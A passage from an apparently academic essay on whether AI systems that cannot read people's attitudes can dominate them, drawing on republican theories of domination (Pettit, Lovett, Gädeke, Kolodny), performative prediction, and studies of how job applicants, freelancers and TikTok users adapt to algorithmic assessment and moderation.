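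Perdomo and colleagues give a coin-tossing example that can be adapted to an office. Imagine that, if managers saw no predictions, 70 per cent of staff who complain in the chat would get a poor annual review, against 30 per cent of the rest. The company then shows managers a predicted risk for each person, and they look harder for faults in people with a high one. Suppose this shifts the true risk from its original level by a fifth of the difference between the prediction and 50 per cent. Predicting 70 per cent for the complainers raises their true rate to 74. The company refits its prediction rule and predicts 74, and the rate becomes 74.8. Further rounds bring it to 75, where it stays.

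At 75 per cent the prediction is exactly right, and refitting changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because a stable rule produces data that never contradict it. The company would see an accurate system and might not realise that it had caused 5 of those 75 percentage points itself.

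More worryingly, a rule can also become more accurate by changing the outcomes it predicts. In the same example, the rule with the smallest average squared error predicts about an 83 per cent chance of a poor review for complainers, and about 77 per cent of them then get one. The prediction is too high, but it makes the outcomes less uncertain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is predicting people as they are, from steering, which is moving them to where they are easier to predict. A company could steer complainers towards poor reviews without intending to, if it picked whichever rule had the lowest error once in use.

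Refitting doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and small changes in the rule don't change people's data too much, and that it can fail to if any of their conditions is missing. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that periodic refitting could perform badly, converge slowly or never converge.

A refitted rule does change in response to the people under it, but only in aggregate. If one employee out of a thousand changes how she writes, her own score may change at once, while the rule barely changes. She can't plead with it or earn its trust. If three hundred employees change how they write together, the next version of the rule will be different.

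### Who does the mind-reading?

The anthropologist Graeber (2012) argued in *Dead zones of the imagination* that the powerful usually understand their subordinates worse than their subordinates understand them. To influence someone without violence, you need some idea of what they want and how they see you. Violence works even on people you don't understand at all, and a threat of violence requires only that they understand the threat. Those who can rely on fear therefore needn't imagine other people's points of view, while those who are afraid have to do so constantly. Graeber called this work interpretive labour.

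One of Graeber's examples is a restaurant kitchen where something has gone badly wrong. The angry boss comes in, doesn't listen to the explanations, blames the new employee and threatens to fire him. The workers, who can't fire anyone, have to find out what happened so that it doesn't happen again. Servants, similarly, tend to know a great deal about the families they work for, while the families know little about them. Graeber allowed for an exception when the two sides are evenly matched. Opposing generals, for example, have good reason to try to understand each other's thinking.

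He also described doing interpretive labour to no purpose. While arranging power of attorney over his mother's bank account, he tried so hard to seem sympathetic to the notary and the bank staff that he printed his name on the signature line. The people he was trying to please mostly had no power to bend the rules. An employee who words her messages politely to please a word filter makes the same mistake.

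Ignorance also has disadvantages for the powerful. Graeber cites the political scientist David Apter's observation that the more coercion a government uses, the less information it tends to get. People bombard a fairly democratic government with explanations and demands, but tell a repressive one as little as they can, so it has to rely on spies and secret police. On this view, a company that has frightened its staff into silence has more reason to buy software that infers what they think. But Graeber doubted that watching people gives much power by itself. He wrote that without guards to punish the prisoners, the observer in Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, would be no more than a neighbourhood gossip.

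Graeber's evidence is mostly everyday observation and fieldwork, which illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. Psychologists have tried to test a related idea. Susan Fiske's *Controlling other people* (1993) gives three reasons why powerful people pay little attention to their subordinates and rely on stereotypes instead. They don't need to pay attention, because their own outcomes don't depend on the subordinate. They often can't, because too many people and problems compete for their attention. Those who like to dominate may not want to. Software removes the second reason, since it can process every message from a thousand people, but the first remains because the company can still dismiss someone without knowing anything about her.

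Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, argued that power makes people worse at taking another's perspective. In one experiment, they prompted participants to think about having either high or low power, then asked them to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. The high-power group was more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

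In another of their experiments, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone (the high-power group) or when someone had power over them (the low-power group). They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and who sent the friend a sarcastic email calling the restaurant marvellous. The students knew that the meal had been bad, but the friend did not. They all rated how sincere the friend would think the email was. The average rating was 3.74 in the high-power group and 4.84 in the low-power group, so the high-power group had apparently taken less account of what the friend couldn't know. The difference was large (d = 0.77, about three-quarters of a standard deviation), but with so few students the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.12 to 1.41.

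The restaurant result did not replicate. Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the study with 2,969 people in Many Labs 3, a project that re-ran ten psychological findings at many universities and online. The two groups gave almost identical ratings (3.75 and 3.80; d = 0.03, interval −0.04 to 0.10), and only about one sample in twenty showed a significant effect. The forehead result looks doubtful too. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the test in person and ran versions online in the United States and Britain. Results went in the expected direction only in the American online sample, and the overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33 that includes 1, meaning no effect.

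Lammers and colleagues defend the method of asking people to recall an experience of power. They found that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, which might explain why some replications fail. Ebersole's team found no stronger effect among people who wrote longer accounts, though length is only a rough guide to ease of recall. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* raises a different problem, which is that researchers don't control how people remember. Someone who dwells on the details of an old situation may be warming up the skills that the next task tests. The same paper cites a study in which people of lower social status showed more activity in the brain systems used for thinking about other minds, which fits Graeber's account but doesn't show that their position caused the difference.

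The failed replications count against the claim that remembering having power for a few minutes makes people worse at judging what others know, but they are much weaker evidence about real employers. Fiske's point that the powerful don't need to pay attention to those under them is about incentives, and it would hold even if bosses were as good at perspective-taking as everyone else. It also helps explain how people can adapt so thoroughly to software that understands nothing about them, since the less powerful have always done much of the predicting.

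### Which effects need a model of the person?

People censor themselves only if the powerful party's treatment of them depends on something they say or do, or they believe it does. The word filter meets this condition. Public praise requires only a rule that rewards it, such as the chat score. A rule that is secret or often refitted can also make people guess and be too cautious, even if the powerful party has no model of any individual. A model of a person here means a representation of what she in particular believes, wants and is likely to do next, not just a single score.

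Software that infers employees' attitudes from harmless messages is a borderline case. It can estimate from patterns across thousands of employees that someone is discontented without representing why she is or what she would do about it. That is enough to make people act contented all day, but not to distinguish an employee who complains because she wants a better rota from one who is about to resign, or to work out which would give in to a quiet word and which to a threat.

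There are also two ways to discount flattery. One is to raise the cut-off to just under 650, which discounts everybody's praise at the same rate, as if everyone found praise equally easy to write. An employee who writes compliments easily will still get through, and a sincere but shy colleague may not. The other is to adjust for each person, which would require the software to estimate how much effort a compliment takes each of them and to detect when the fluent one has changed tactics. A statistical rule can do part of this, since Björkegren and colleagues allowed for people who differ in how easily they can fake a habit. Following one person's reasons and anticipating her next attempt would take something like theory of mind.

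Such a model matters most for threats and favours fitted to one person, and for a courtier's long effort to win a tyrant's favour. An employee who has reached 600 can stop thanking her managers. But if the software keeps updating its assessment of her based on what she seems to be trying to do, she never learns how much praise would be enough.

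## Can someone dominate without reading or reacting to the people in their power?

Imagine two Romans, Lucius and Gaius, who each inherit an estate with forty slaves and never look at any of them. Lucius could ride out tomorrow, ask who has been grumbling and have that person whipped, but he can't be bothered. Gaius couldn't find out who was grumbling if he tried, because he lives overseas and sends written orders to a steward who follows them to the letter and never writes back. If Gaius orders the sale of ten slaves, the steward draws ten names out of a jar. All Gaius knows about the estate is that he owns forty people and that the steward obeys him.

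Lucius, the master in the standard republican example, is idle rather than kind, and republicans have no doubt that he dominates his slaves. Gaius is a harder case. His slaves can't protect themselves by praising him or keeping quiet, because he will never hear of it, yet he can sell them whenever he likes. An AI agent that can dismiss staff but can't learn what they say is in much the same position. Whether Gaius dominates anyone depends on what a definition of domination requires besides power.

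### Must each side's best choice depend on the other's?

Lovett's 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, comes closest to requiring strategic responsiveness. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, sets out a definition along Lovett's lines. The two parties must be in a social relationship, one must have more power, leaving must be too burdensome for the weaker party, and the weaker party must have no way of checking the stronger one's power. Gaius and his slaves plainly meet every condition except, perhaps, the first. Lovett defines a social relationship as strategic interdependence, in which what people do depends partly on what others do.

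On Cotton's reading in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, two people are in a social relationship only if neither has a dominant strategy, a game theory term for an option that serves a player best whatever the other player does. The term is unrelated to domination in the republican sense. An employee and her boss are in a social relationship because the best way for her to ask for overtime depends on how the boss will take it. Someone buying a newspaper at a busy station isn't in one with the seller, because neither flattery nor rudeness will change the price.

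Cotton objects to Lovett's definition with the example of a factory that dumps its waste on a neighbouring farm. The owner has no conscience, employs good lawyers and security guards, and wants to drive the farmer off the land, so no payment would stop the dumping. Because nothing the farmer does can make a difference, the owner has a dominant strategy. On Lovett's definition, the two are therefore not in a social relationship, and the owner doesn't dominate the farmer, however much damage the factory does. Yet an owner who sometimes gave in to pleading might count as dominating the farmer.

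The same thing can happen on Gaius's estate. Suppose his forty slaves will earn him 10 if they stay and nothing if they run away, and a dealer offers him 6 for all of them now, whatever they do later. Gaius should keep them if they will stay and sell them if they will run away. His best choice depends on theirs, so he has no dominant strategy. If the dealer raises the offer to 12, selling is better whatever the slaves do. On Cotton's reading, this ends the social relationship and therefore the domination. It is hard to believe that a higher bid for the slaves could stop Gaius from dominating them.

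Lovett could answer that a relationship covers everything two parties do over the years, and that a master who doesn't need to care what his slaves do about one sale will have reason to care about something else. This answer works for most masters, but less well for the factory owner, who wants only one thing from the farmer.

Strategic interdependence is also different from strategic responsiveness. When the dealer offers 6, Gaius's best choice depends on what his slaves intend, although he has no way to find out. Two generals who must choose at night which pass to attack and which to defend have the same problem. The factory owner, by contrast, can hear all the farmer's pleas but has no reason to act on them. Lovett's condition concerns what each party stands to gain or lose, so information about the other party is neither necessary nor sufficient for a powerful party to meet it.

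On a weaker reading, dependence in one direction is enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the condition, what the weaker party is likely to do must depend partly on what the stronger party does. Gaius's slaves meet this condition, since they will hide food, say goodbye to their families or run if they expect him to sell them. Lovett's own example of people who aren't in a social relationship doesn't settle which reading is right. He describes families around a lake who each do best by dumping their waste in it, whatever the others do. No family's choice depends on another's, so the families aren't in a social relationship on either reading.

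Lovett has since changed his theory. Andreas Schmidt pointed out that two evenly matched gunslingers can each kill the other at will, so Lovett's 2022 book no longer requires the dominator to be the more powerful party. In their joint paper, Lovett and Pettit define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Under this definition, which does not include strategic interdependence, Gaius's slaves are unfree.

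### Power that falls only on some people

The political theorist Ian Shapiro thinks that republicans count too much as domination. Gädeke quotes him as saying that the capacity to interfere only creates "the potential for domination". In his two best-known examples, powerful people pick on some of those in their reach and leave the others alone.

A playground bully could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows that he beats up only black children. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who hunted for communists in American public life in the 1950s, had the same power to interfere with people on the right as with people on the left, but people on the left had far more reason to fear him. Many people feel that the bully dominates the black children more than the white ones, and that McCarthy dominated socialists more than conservatives. They would be mistaken if domination depended only on the capacity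 to interfere.

To choose a victim, the bully needs only to see the colour of a child's skin. A black child can't get out of a beating by keeping quiet or being friendly, because nothing the child does affects whom the bully picks. McCarthy, by contrast, targeted people with certain opinions, or people he took to have them, so a socialist might have gained something by resigning from a club or burning some letters. If both men are dominators, then domination doesn't require interest in what people think, let alone skill in working it out.

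Shapiro's argument doesn't depend on what the powerful can detect either. The bully can see the white children, but they are safer because he isn't inclined to hit them. So for Shapiro, as long as Lucius and Gaius do nothing, they are alike in having the potential to dominate. If Gaius starts selling ten people a year by lot, all forty have good reason to fear him, and he has begun to use his power against them. Shapiro's examples give no reason to think that not knowing their names would keep this from being domination.

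Republicans who follow Pettit reply that the white children are safe only as long as the bully keeps his present tastes. They can add that being beaten, or being likely to be beaten, is itself a harm, which lets them say that the black children are much worse off without saying that only those children are dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shapiro's cases are strongest against a theory meant to describe every political evil as domination. This reply is fair, but it means that the republican concept of domination doesn't capture the difference in how much the children have to fear.

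Marilyn Friedman would go further than Shapiro and count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Otherwise, she argues, a devoted carer dominates the disabled person she looks after just because she could push them down the stairs. Victoria Costa answers that Friedman's proposal would leave out women who escape interference through "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance". A wife who prevents her husband's violence by charming him every evening has suffered no interference, yet he still dominates her.

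Costa's answer succeeds against Friedman because it shows that domination doesn't require interference, but it doesn't show that domination can occur without responsiveness. Charming the husband works because he notices the charm and softens, so he has the ability that Gaius lacks. Anyone who thinks that a dominator must be able to read and react to people can agree with everything Costa says about the husband.

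### What does a dominator have to know?

Pettit argues that people can be dominated without knowing it. He describes someone who learns only later that, for a time, another person had the power to interfere in their basic liberties. Looking back, they will conclude that they were not fully free, although they felt no fear and deferred to nobody. People can't adjust to a power they don't know about, so domination can't depend on self-censorship, flattery or any other kind of anticipation.

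Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny to decide whether one person is in another's power. B has the power to interfere with A if B would interfere after deciding to, with everything else held fixed as far as possible, including what everybody else decides. On the view that Simpson is examining, having this power is enough for B to dominate A. If Gaius decided to sell all forty slaves, the steward would sell them, so by this test Gaius dominates them, whether or not he could recognize them.

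However, Pettit also requires dominators to know that they have power. He argues in the 2026 paper that someone without this knowledge has only a material power and can't choose to use it. Gaius knows that he can sell his slaves, so he meets this requirement.

Gädeke reports that an earlier version of the requirement, from a 2008 essay by Pettit, was stricter because the powerful party also had to be aware of the particular person's vulnerability. On this version, a mugger with a gun doesn't dominate someone at the far end of the park whom he hasn't seen yet, and a visitor who slips behind a tree before he looks round escapes his domination completely. Pettit accepts this even when only the visitor's own caution kept the mugger from noticing. He therefore disagrees with Costa about some kinds of avoidance, since he thinks a person can completely escape a stranger's domination by hiding. A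 wife can't do the same by keeping out of her husband's way, because he knows that he has a wife.

Gaius can dominate his slaves by this standard even though he has never noticed any of them. Gädeke points out in a note that slavery, unlike a mugging, lasts beyond any one encounter. A slave who hides behind a tree when her master rides past is still his slave. The two cases also differ in the means of interference. A gunman must know where his victim is, but a master can sell a slave he has never noticed if he has a title of ownership and a steward to carry out the order. A dominator needs only enough knowledge to use the power in question, and how much that is varies greatly. For example, an employer needs to know even less about a worker to close her whole plant than to dismiss her individually.

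This fits Pettit's 2012 claim that a dominator must have "the cognitive resources required for interference". *Up Close and Personal*, a paper about domination at work, takes the phrase to mean some knowledge of the effects of one's actions and some ability to aim them at people, though it finds the exact requirement hard to specify. A slave owner who deals with his slaves face to face clearly has both. But Pettit also says that the distant owners of a large corporation can dominate its workers, whom they may know only as numbers on a page. He also counts a corporation as dominating a town that its departure would ruin, although the directors may not know which restaurants would close or which school would lose its teachers. If those owners know enough to dominate, so does Gaius, who at least knows that there are forty slaves.

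On Pettit's account, people who have no choice in how they use their power don't dominate. *Up Close and Personal* gives the example of someone forced at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The guard may know everything about the prisoner, down to his moods and fears, but doesn't dominate him, because the prisoner is locked up by the will of the person with the gun. Close knowledge of people is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for domination on this account.

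Ignorance does limit how Gaius can interfere. He can remove options by having everyone locked in at night, but he can't punish the one slave who sang, because he will never know who it was. Threatening to do so would frighten nobody who understood his situation. Lucius could single out one singer and let the others sing, which gives him finer power over each of them, but he doesn't need that finer power to take the option away from them all.

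### Making plans and following them

Pettit distinguishes plan-making agents, which work out a plan for each situation, from plan-taking agents, which apply ready-made plans. The distinction shows how little a dominator might have to notice. Suppose Gaius tires of writing letters and leaves the steward standing orders to sell ten slaves whenever the price of grain falls below a certain level and to cut everybody's rations after a bad harvest. The steward now has to watch the grain market and the harvest, but not the slaves.

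In Pettit's example, lifeguards would dominate bathers if nothing limited their power to ban them from the water. The lifeguards do look at people, but only need to check certain things, such as how well someone swims or whether they have been drinking. A bather can't win them over if they have no plan for bathers who try. A group that makes plans, such as a local council, could choose a policy for each occasion and so might take people's reactions into account, but it needn't do so to dominate. Pettit says that a council would dominate the residents of one part of town if it had the power to discriminate against them, and it could use a map to do that without reading their reactions.

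Whether a system is a plan-taker or a plan-maker therefore doesn't determine whether it reads people. A plan-taker could have a plan for every mood its victims might show, and a plan-maker could solve new problems without considering anyone's feelings. Planning matters when the goal itself depends on people's reactions. If Gaius wanted his slaves to love him, he could make little progress without finding out how they felt.

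One sentence of the 2026 paper seems to require more. Pettit writes that a group dominates if it can use interference to control how someone exercises their basic liberties. By "control" he means bringing something about reliably as circumstances vary, guided by representations of those circumstances. If Gaius wanted to silence his slaves, he could order forty gags, but he would never learn whether anyone had slipped theirs off. On a strict reading, he can't control whether they speak, but on a looser reading he can, because he can take away the option of speaking freely. The council example favours the looser reading, since a council can discriminate against a neighbourhood without checking how each resident responds. Even the strict reading requires only information about what people do, not what they think.

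### Groups that have to read one another

Simpson objects that any few people could gang up on a passer-by, so republicans must say that everyone is always dominated. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can alone. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, partly because it would be sensible for him to ingratiate himself with the masters, and Pettit had said that nobody becomes free by "keeping them sweet".

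Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who runs in a city park every evening. Many people live near her route, and any two of them could attack her together. But a pair can't act as a team unless each wants to attack her together, each knows that the other wants to, and both know of an obvious way to do it, such as a place to meet. Neighbours who lack this knowledge of each other don't dominate her, although they might come to do so, and she doesn't need to charm every household near the park.

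In some groups, members already know they can count on one another to act together. In one example, a black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and each knows that if one of them tells the newcomer to get out, the rest will help. They dominate the newcomer even if nobody says a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a homeless man enters an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners can count on one another, and on the staff, to have him thrown out.

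To dominate someone, the members of such a loose group have to understand one another well, because otherwise they can't act together, but they don't have to understand the person they dominate. The diners don't have to know what the homeless man wants, and would probably have him removed whatever it was. The café customers have to notice the newcomer's colour but don't need to know the newcomer's opinions. A single master with a steward can dominate without even the understanding that members of a group need of one another.

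The reply to Simpson also weakens the link between flattery and domination. With only three masters, two could easily come to an understanding, so the slave may have good reason to flatter them before they have any joint power over him. Lovett and Pettit accept this and compare the eyeball test to checking whether a child's measles spots have gone. Clear skin is a sign that a child who had measles has recovered, but spots alone don't prove that a child has measles, since they may have another cause. In the same way, a reason to defer to people doesn't prove that they already have power to interfere. Gaius, by contrast, has power over his slaves, but they have no reason to flatter him.

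### Rank and standing

In a 2023 book that Pettit examines in the 2026 paper, Kolodny argues that people object to masters and lords chiefly because of subordination, the condition of ranking below another person. A person can be subordinate to someone who has power over them, who has more power than they do over third parties, or who gets more respect for no good reason. But the difference must also affect how the people involved act or feel. The stronger party may use or welcome the power, or the weaker party may submit to it, for example by feeling fear or by being grateful that nothing has happened.

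Pettit notes, as Kolodny does not, that a powerful person could end someone's subordination by declining to use or welcome the power, and a weak person could end it by refusing to submit. Neither step would end domination. Lucius, who enjoys being a landowner, probably subordinates his slaves. It is unclear whether Gaius subordinates his. They may fear him, which points towards subordination, but Kolodny says that subordination arises only among people who interact in genuine relationships, and it is hard to see how Gaius could have one with forty names in a jar.

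Kolodny also restricts subordination to natural persons. He calls it a kind of category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body, and by the same reasoning no one could rank below a piece of software. He grants that being subject to the power of something other than a person, such as a state, may be objectionable, but he finds this complaint less intuitive than that of being beneath someone else. This may explain part of the strong claim's appeal. People may deny that a blind and indifferent power is really a master because they notice that it doesn't look down on anyone. If so, their intuition is about rank and doesn't count against saying that the power dominates.

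Gädeke also connects domination with standing, but she bases it on social norms and practices rather than on the interaction between two people. A capacity to interfere is dominating only if those norms and practices support it, so that it would persist if circumstances changed. A rapist who finds a woman alone would lose the power to attack her if a witness appeared in a society that takes rape seriously, but witnesses and police would make no difference in one that treats rape as rough flirting. Gädeke applies the same test to a school bully. He dominates children who like *Star Wars* if the other pupils and the staff at least tacitly accept such children as acceptable targets.

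By this test, Gaius dominates his slaves because Roman law and custom give him a position over them. Gädeke says that domination isn't something a person does or refrains from doing, so it makes no difference that he takes no interest in the estate. She also describes systemic domination, which has no particular dominator. Even if a woman in the society that excuses rape lived and worked only with other women, she would still be subject to norms that determine what her refusals mean and that she has no say in. She can escape the mugger by hiding behind a tree, but she remains subject to those norms.

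Rafeeq Hasan goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate, because domination is always power that a society treats as rightful. On his view, a mob boss who extorts money from shopkeepers uses mere force, and slavery would also have been mere force if nobody had ever regarded the owners' power as legitimate. So for Hasan, the institution that recognises Gaius's letters as orders dominates the forty slaves.

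Blunt raises a difficulty for a related view, which ties domination to official institutions. Traffickers today hold people in debt bondage illegally, yet the victims' position is hardly distinguishable from slavery. Hasan could say that the traffickers' own circle accepts their authority, but the victims would have the same complaint if it didn't. Lovett, as Blunt reports him, thinks that abolishing slavery on paper would make no fundamental difference if owners kept enough power to hold people. Lovett's position is more convincing on this point, since a captive is no less subject to someone's will when the neighbours disapprove.

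### The greengrocer

On structural accounts, norms, markets and institutions can themselves dominate people. A common example is Havel's greengrocer, who displays the regime's slogans in his shop window. Nobody has to supervise him, and he is both a victim of the system and a small part of it. Sharon Krause gives the example of her mother, who insisted that she take smaller, more "ladylike" steps, passing on expectations about women that had presumably governed her mother's own walk too.

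The greengrocer censors himself under a system that can react to him, because someone in it would notice an empty window. A neighbour might mention it, an official might write it down, and a manager might pass him over for a better job, without any of them knowing the whole story. His case shows that strategic responsiveness can be spread across many people, with no single mind doing all the noticing and reacting. It doesn't show that domination is possible without strategic responsiveness, though it may seem to at first.

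Markets are a better example of power without attention. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans complained that workers who own no land or tools have to find some employer, even though no particular employer compels them. Alex Gourevitch, who has revived their argument, says that a Roman slave likewise had many masters, because ordinary citizens upheld the law of slavery and helped to catch runaways. Most of these citizens would never have heard of any given slave, so to count them all as dominators, Gourevitch has to relax Pettit's requirement of knowledge and aim.

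*Up Close and Personal* replies that these people cause domination but do not themselves dominate. They bring it about that a slave has an owner or that a worker needs a boss, and that is reason enough to oppose what they do. Lovett and Pettit take a similar view of social structures, which they think dominate only in a derived sense, by making it easier for agents to dominate. Hasan calls this the facilitation view and rejects it because it treats a slave owner and a bandit as essentially alike.

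This dispute is partly about words, since both sides want to change the same laws, but it matters for a system that can't notice people. If structures can dominate, the system can dominate without being an agent, and its inability to respond doesn't matter. If they can't, the system dominates only if it is an agent with a choice about whether to interfere. Otherwise, the domination belongs to whoever is behind it.

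### What follows for the strong and weak claims

Gaius lacks strategic responsiveness, so if he dominates anyone, he is a counterexample to the strong claim that an AI system without it dominates no one.

| If domination requires | Does Gaius dominate his slaves? | What becomes of the strong claim? |
|---|---|---|
| That each side's best choice depend on the other's | Yes, but perhaps not if his best choice is the same whatever they do | False, because he can meet this condition without noticing anything |
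| Power in use, or likely to be used, against people like them | Only once they have reason to expect a sale | False, because a sale by lot is enough |
| Power whose holder knows of it and knows enough to use it | Yes | False |
| A position that social norms support | Yes | False |
| Power that people regard as rightful | The institution of slavery does, through him | False, and the attention of individuals is irrelevant |
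| Nothing more than structures that leave people no say | Yes, as part of the system of slavery | False, and the system needn't be an agent |

None of these accounts yields the strong claim as it stands. Lovett's 2010 condition comes closest, and it could be adapted to say that a dominator must be able to discover that its best choice depends on what someone does, and to act accordingly. That would exclude Gaius, but it would also exclude Cotton's factory owner, and it would mean that Gaius could stop being a dominator by sacking an informant. Someone who accepts those results can keep the strong claim, but they will need a reason that Lovett's book doesn't give.

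Gädeke's and Kolodny's views do limit when an AI system could dominate or subordinate people, but for reasons unrelated to whether it notices their attitudes. Gädeke sets aside the case of a deity or an alien so powerful that it would need no support from human practices. Software that dismisses people with the backing of a company and the courts fits her account well enough, but a machine that overpowered everyone by itself would fall outside it. For Kolodny, an AI system could never subordinate anyone, even if it had theory of mind and followed their every word, because it isn't a natural person.

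The weak claim, that such a system may dominate people without the usual self-censorship and flattery, is more plausible. It fits Pettit's view that the link between domination and people's fear or deference is contingent. Lucius's slaves have reason to be careful in case he one day takes an interest, whereas Gaius's slaves have reason to be afraid but no reason to be careful about what they say. They will still adapt to him, by hiding food or planning an escape, but they do so to prepare for what he may do, not for how he may react to them.

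The greengrocer example complicates this. Gaius's slaves live with a steward and with one another. If the steward had any discretion, they would soon watch what they said around him, even though Gaius heard nothing. So the weak claim holds for a system that can't read people only if nobody between the system and those people can read them either.

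## Do people already censor themselves or flatter in front of AI systems?

Many people change their behaviour when they think software is assessing them, and some hold things back because they fear it. Researchers have found much less flattery. Most of the people they studied seem to have been guessing what a program rewards or punishes, as an employee might with a secret word filter, rather than trying to win it over.

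People may adapt to software because they want a better score, fear a penalty or hope for goodwill. Of these motives, fear of a penalty is the best evidence of domination, because on Pettit's account, offering people a reward they can refuse doesn't interfere with them.

### Applying for a place

People describe themselves as more analytical when they learn that an AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of this effect with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Some learned that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the others learned that a person would. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. The AI group averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, and the other group averaged 5.59 (d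 = 0.44). The AI group also rated itself less intuitive, by about the same margin.

The participants had no information about either assessor's standards. They assumed that an AI would care more about analysis than a person would, and this belief explained part of the difference in how they presented themselves.

People also present themselves differently to human assessors, so another of the studies included a group who described themselves with no assessor. Among the 1,138 people who completed both stages of that study, this group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. The difference from the group with no assessor was therefore more than twice as large for people facing an AI as for people facing a human. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have got the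 job with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

People may behave differently when something is at stake than they do in imaginary applications. In a further study, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they entered a real research pool. Those facing an algorithm again ranked the analytical traits higher, but the effect was small (r = 0.11). The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork and got 278 usable applications. The difference there was modest too (d = 0.25, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49), and they couldn't guarantee random assignment.

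The participants in these studies mainly wanted a better score to gain a place, and nobody was threatening to take one away. Fear of being judged badly may also have played a part. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to resemble the US population, the effect seemed stronger among those who worried more about negative evaluation, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

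The applicants came closest to self-censorship in a set of exploratory questions, where people facing an AI played down their creativity, willingness to take risks and attention to ethical and social considerations. An applicant who leaves out her ethical concerns because she expects software to mark her down for them is withholding something she would otherwise say, while moving "logical" up a list of her qualities only changes what she emphasises.

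Two more experiments by Goergen and colleagues bear on whether a fixed rule would explain all this equally well. They scored each participant by adding up the ranks of the four analytical traits, so a lower total meant that people presented themselves as more analytical. In the first experiment, with 2,321 people, the median total was 18 for those facing an algorithm and 20 for those facing a person. A third group wrote down reasons why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and their median was also 20. In the second, with 2,370 people, one group wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human did (21 against 20).

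So people act on their beliefs about an assessor, and a few minutes' thought can change those beliefs. But the participants only needed beliefs about which traits score well. They would have done the same for a formula that gave a point for each analytical trait. Nothing in the results suggests that they expected the algorithm to notice exaggeration or penalize them for it.

### Staying on the platform

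Freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr have more to lose, because they lose part of their income if a platform closes their account. In *Pacifying the Algorithm*, Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of digital freelancers. They found that workers undervalued their own work, avoided drawing attention to themselves, contacted fewer clients and kept their emotions in check so that they could remain on the platform. They call these habits "anticipatory compliance practices".

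The freelancers' main motive is fear of a penalty, and the power they fear is real. They may be wrong about how it works, because the platforms explain little and change their systems often, so the freelancers comply with rules they have partly guessed. The comments don't show how common these habits are, because they come from people who chose to write in a forum and who may worry more than most freelancers.

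Despite "pacifying" in the paper's title, most of these habits are ways of avoiding attention. De la Boétie's courtiers wanted the tyrant to notice their devotion, whereas a freelancer who stays under the radar hopes to go unnoticed. She would behave the same way if she believed that a fixed rule flagged accounts for sending too many messages. Keeping one's emotions in check is harder to explain as a response to software alone. A freelancer who stays calm with a rude client may be worried about what the client will tell the platform. Clients would then be like Gaius's steward, if the steward had any discretion, because they would notice things that the distant power can't.

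People who post videos on TikTok adapt differently. They write "seggs" for "sex", "unalive" for "kill" and "le$bean" for "lesbian", hoping that the platform's moderation software won't recognise the words. Some caption a video of someone in a swimsuit "fake body" so that the software won't take it for nudity. As with calling a strike a picnic, a word filter is enough to explain this. The motive is again fear of a penalty, since TikTok can remove a video or show it to hardly anyone. Using a code word is a mild form of self-censorship, because the speaker gives up a word but still gets the message across.

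In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), a researcher who studied self-censorship says that TikTok users of all backgrounds do it, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups.

Users' fears of censorship don't always match their own experience. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on the platform. Only 12.8 per cent reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1 per cent that it had suppressed something. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that the software censors posts about social justice movements, but they were not significantly more likely to have posted about them or to have had such posts removed or suppressed. With only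 24 nonbinary respondents, this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the survey found similar mismatches for other groups. The researchers suggest that some of these beliefs may come from other people's reports or from wider experience of prejudice.

Low removal figures don't show that moderation has little influence, because they don't count the videos people reworded or never made. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applies here, since someone who always writes "seggs" instead of "sex" to avoid removal may never lose a video. Users also have trouble finding out whether they were right to worry, because a suppressed video, unlike a removed one, stays on the platform and gets few views, as a dull one does.

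TikTok users fear other users as well as software. When Ungless and colleagues asked why the platform removes videos that don't break its published guidelines, respondents thought the most likely reason was that other users had reported the videos. A word filter explains why people use code words like "le$bean", but not why they worry about hostile viewers who know what those words mean.

### Instructions to the reviewer

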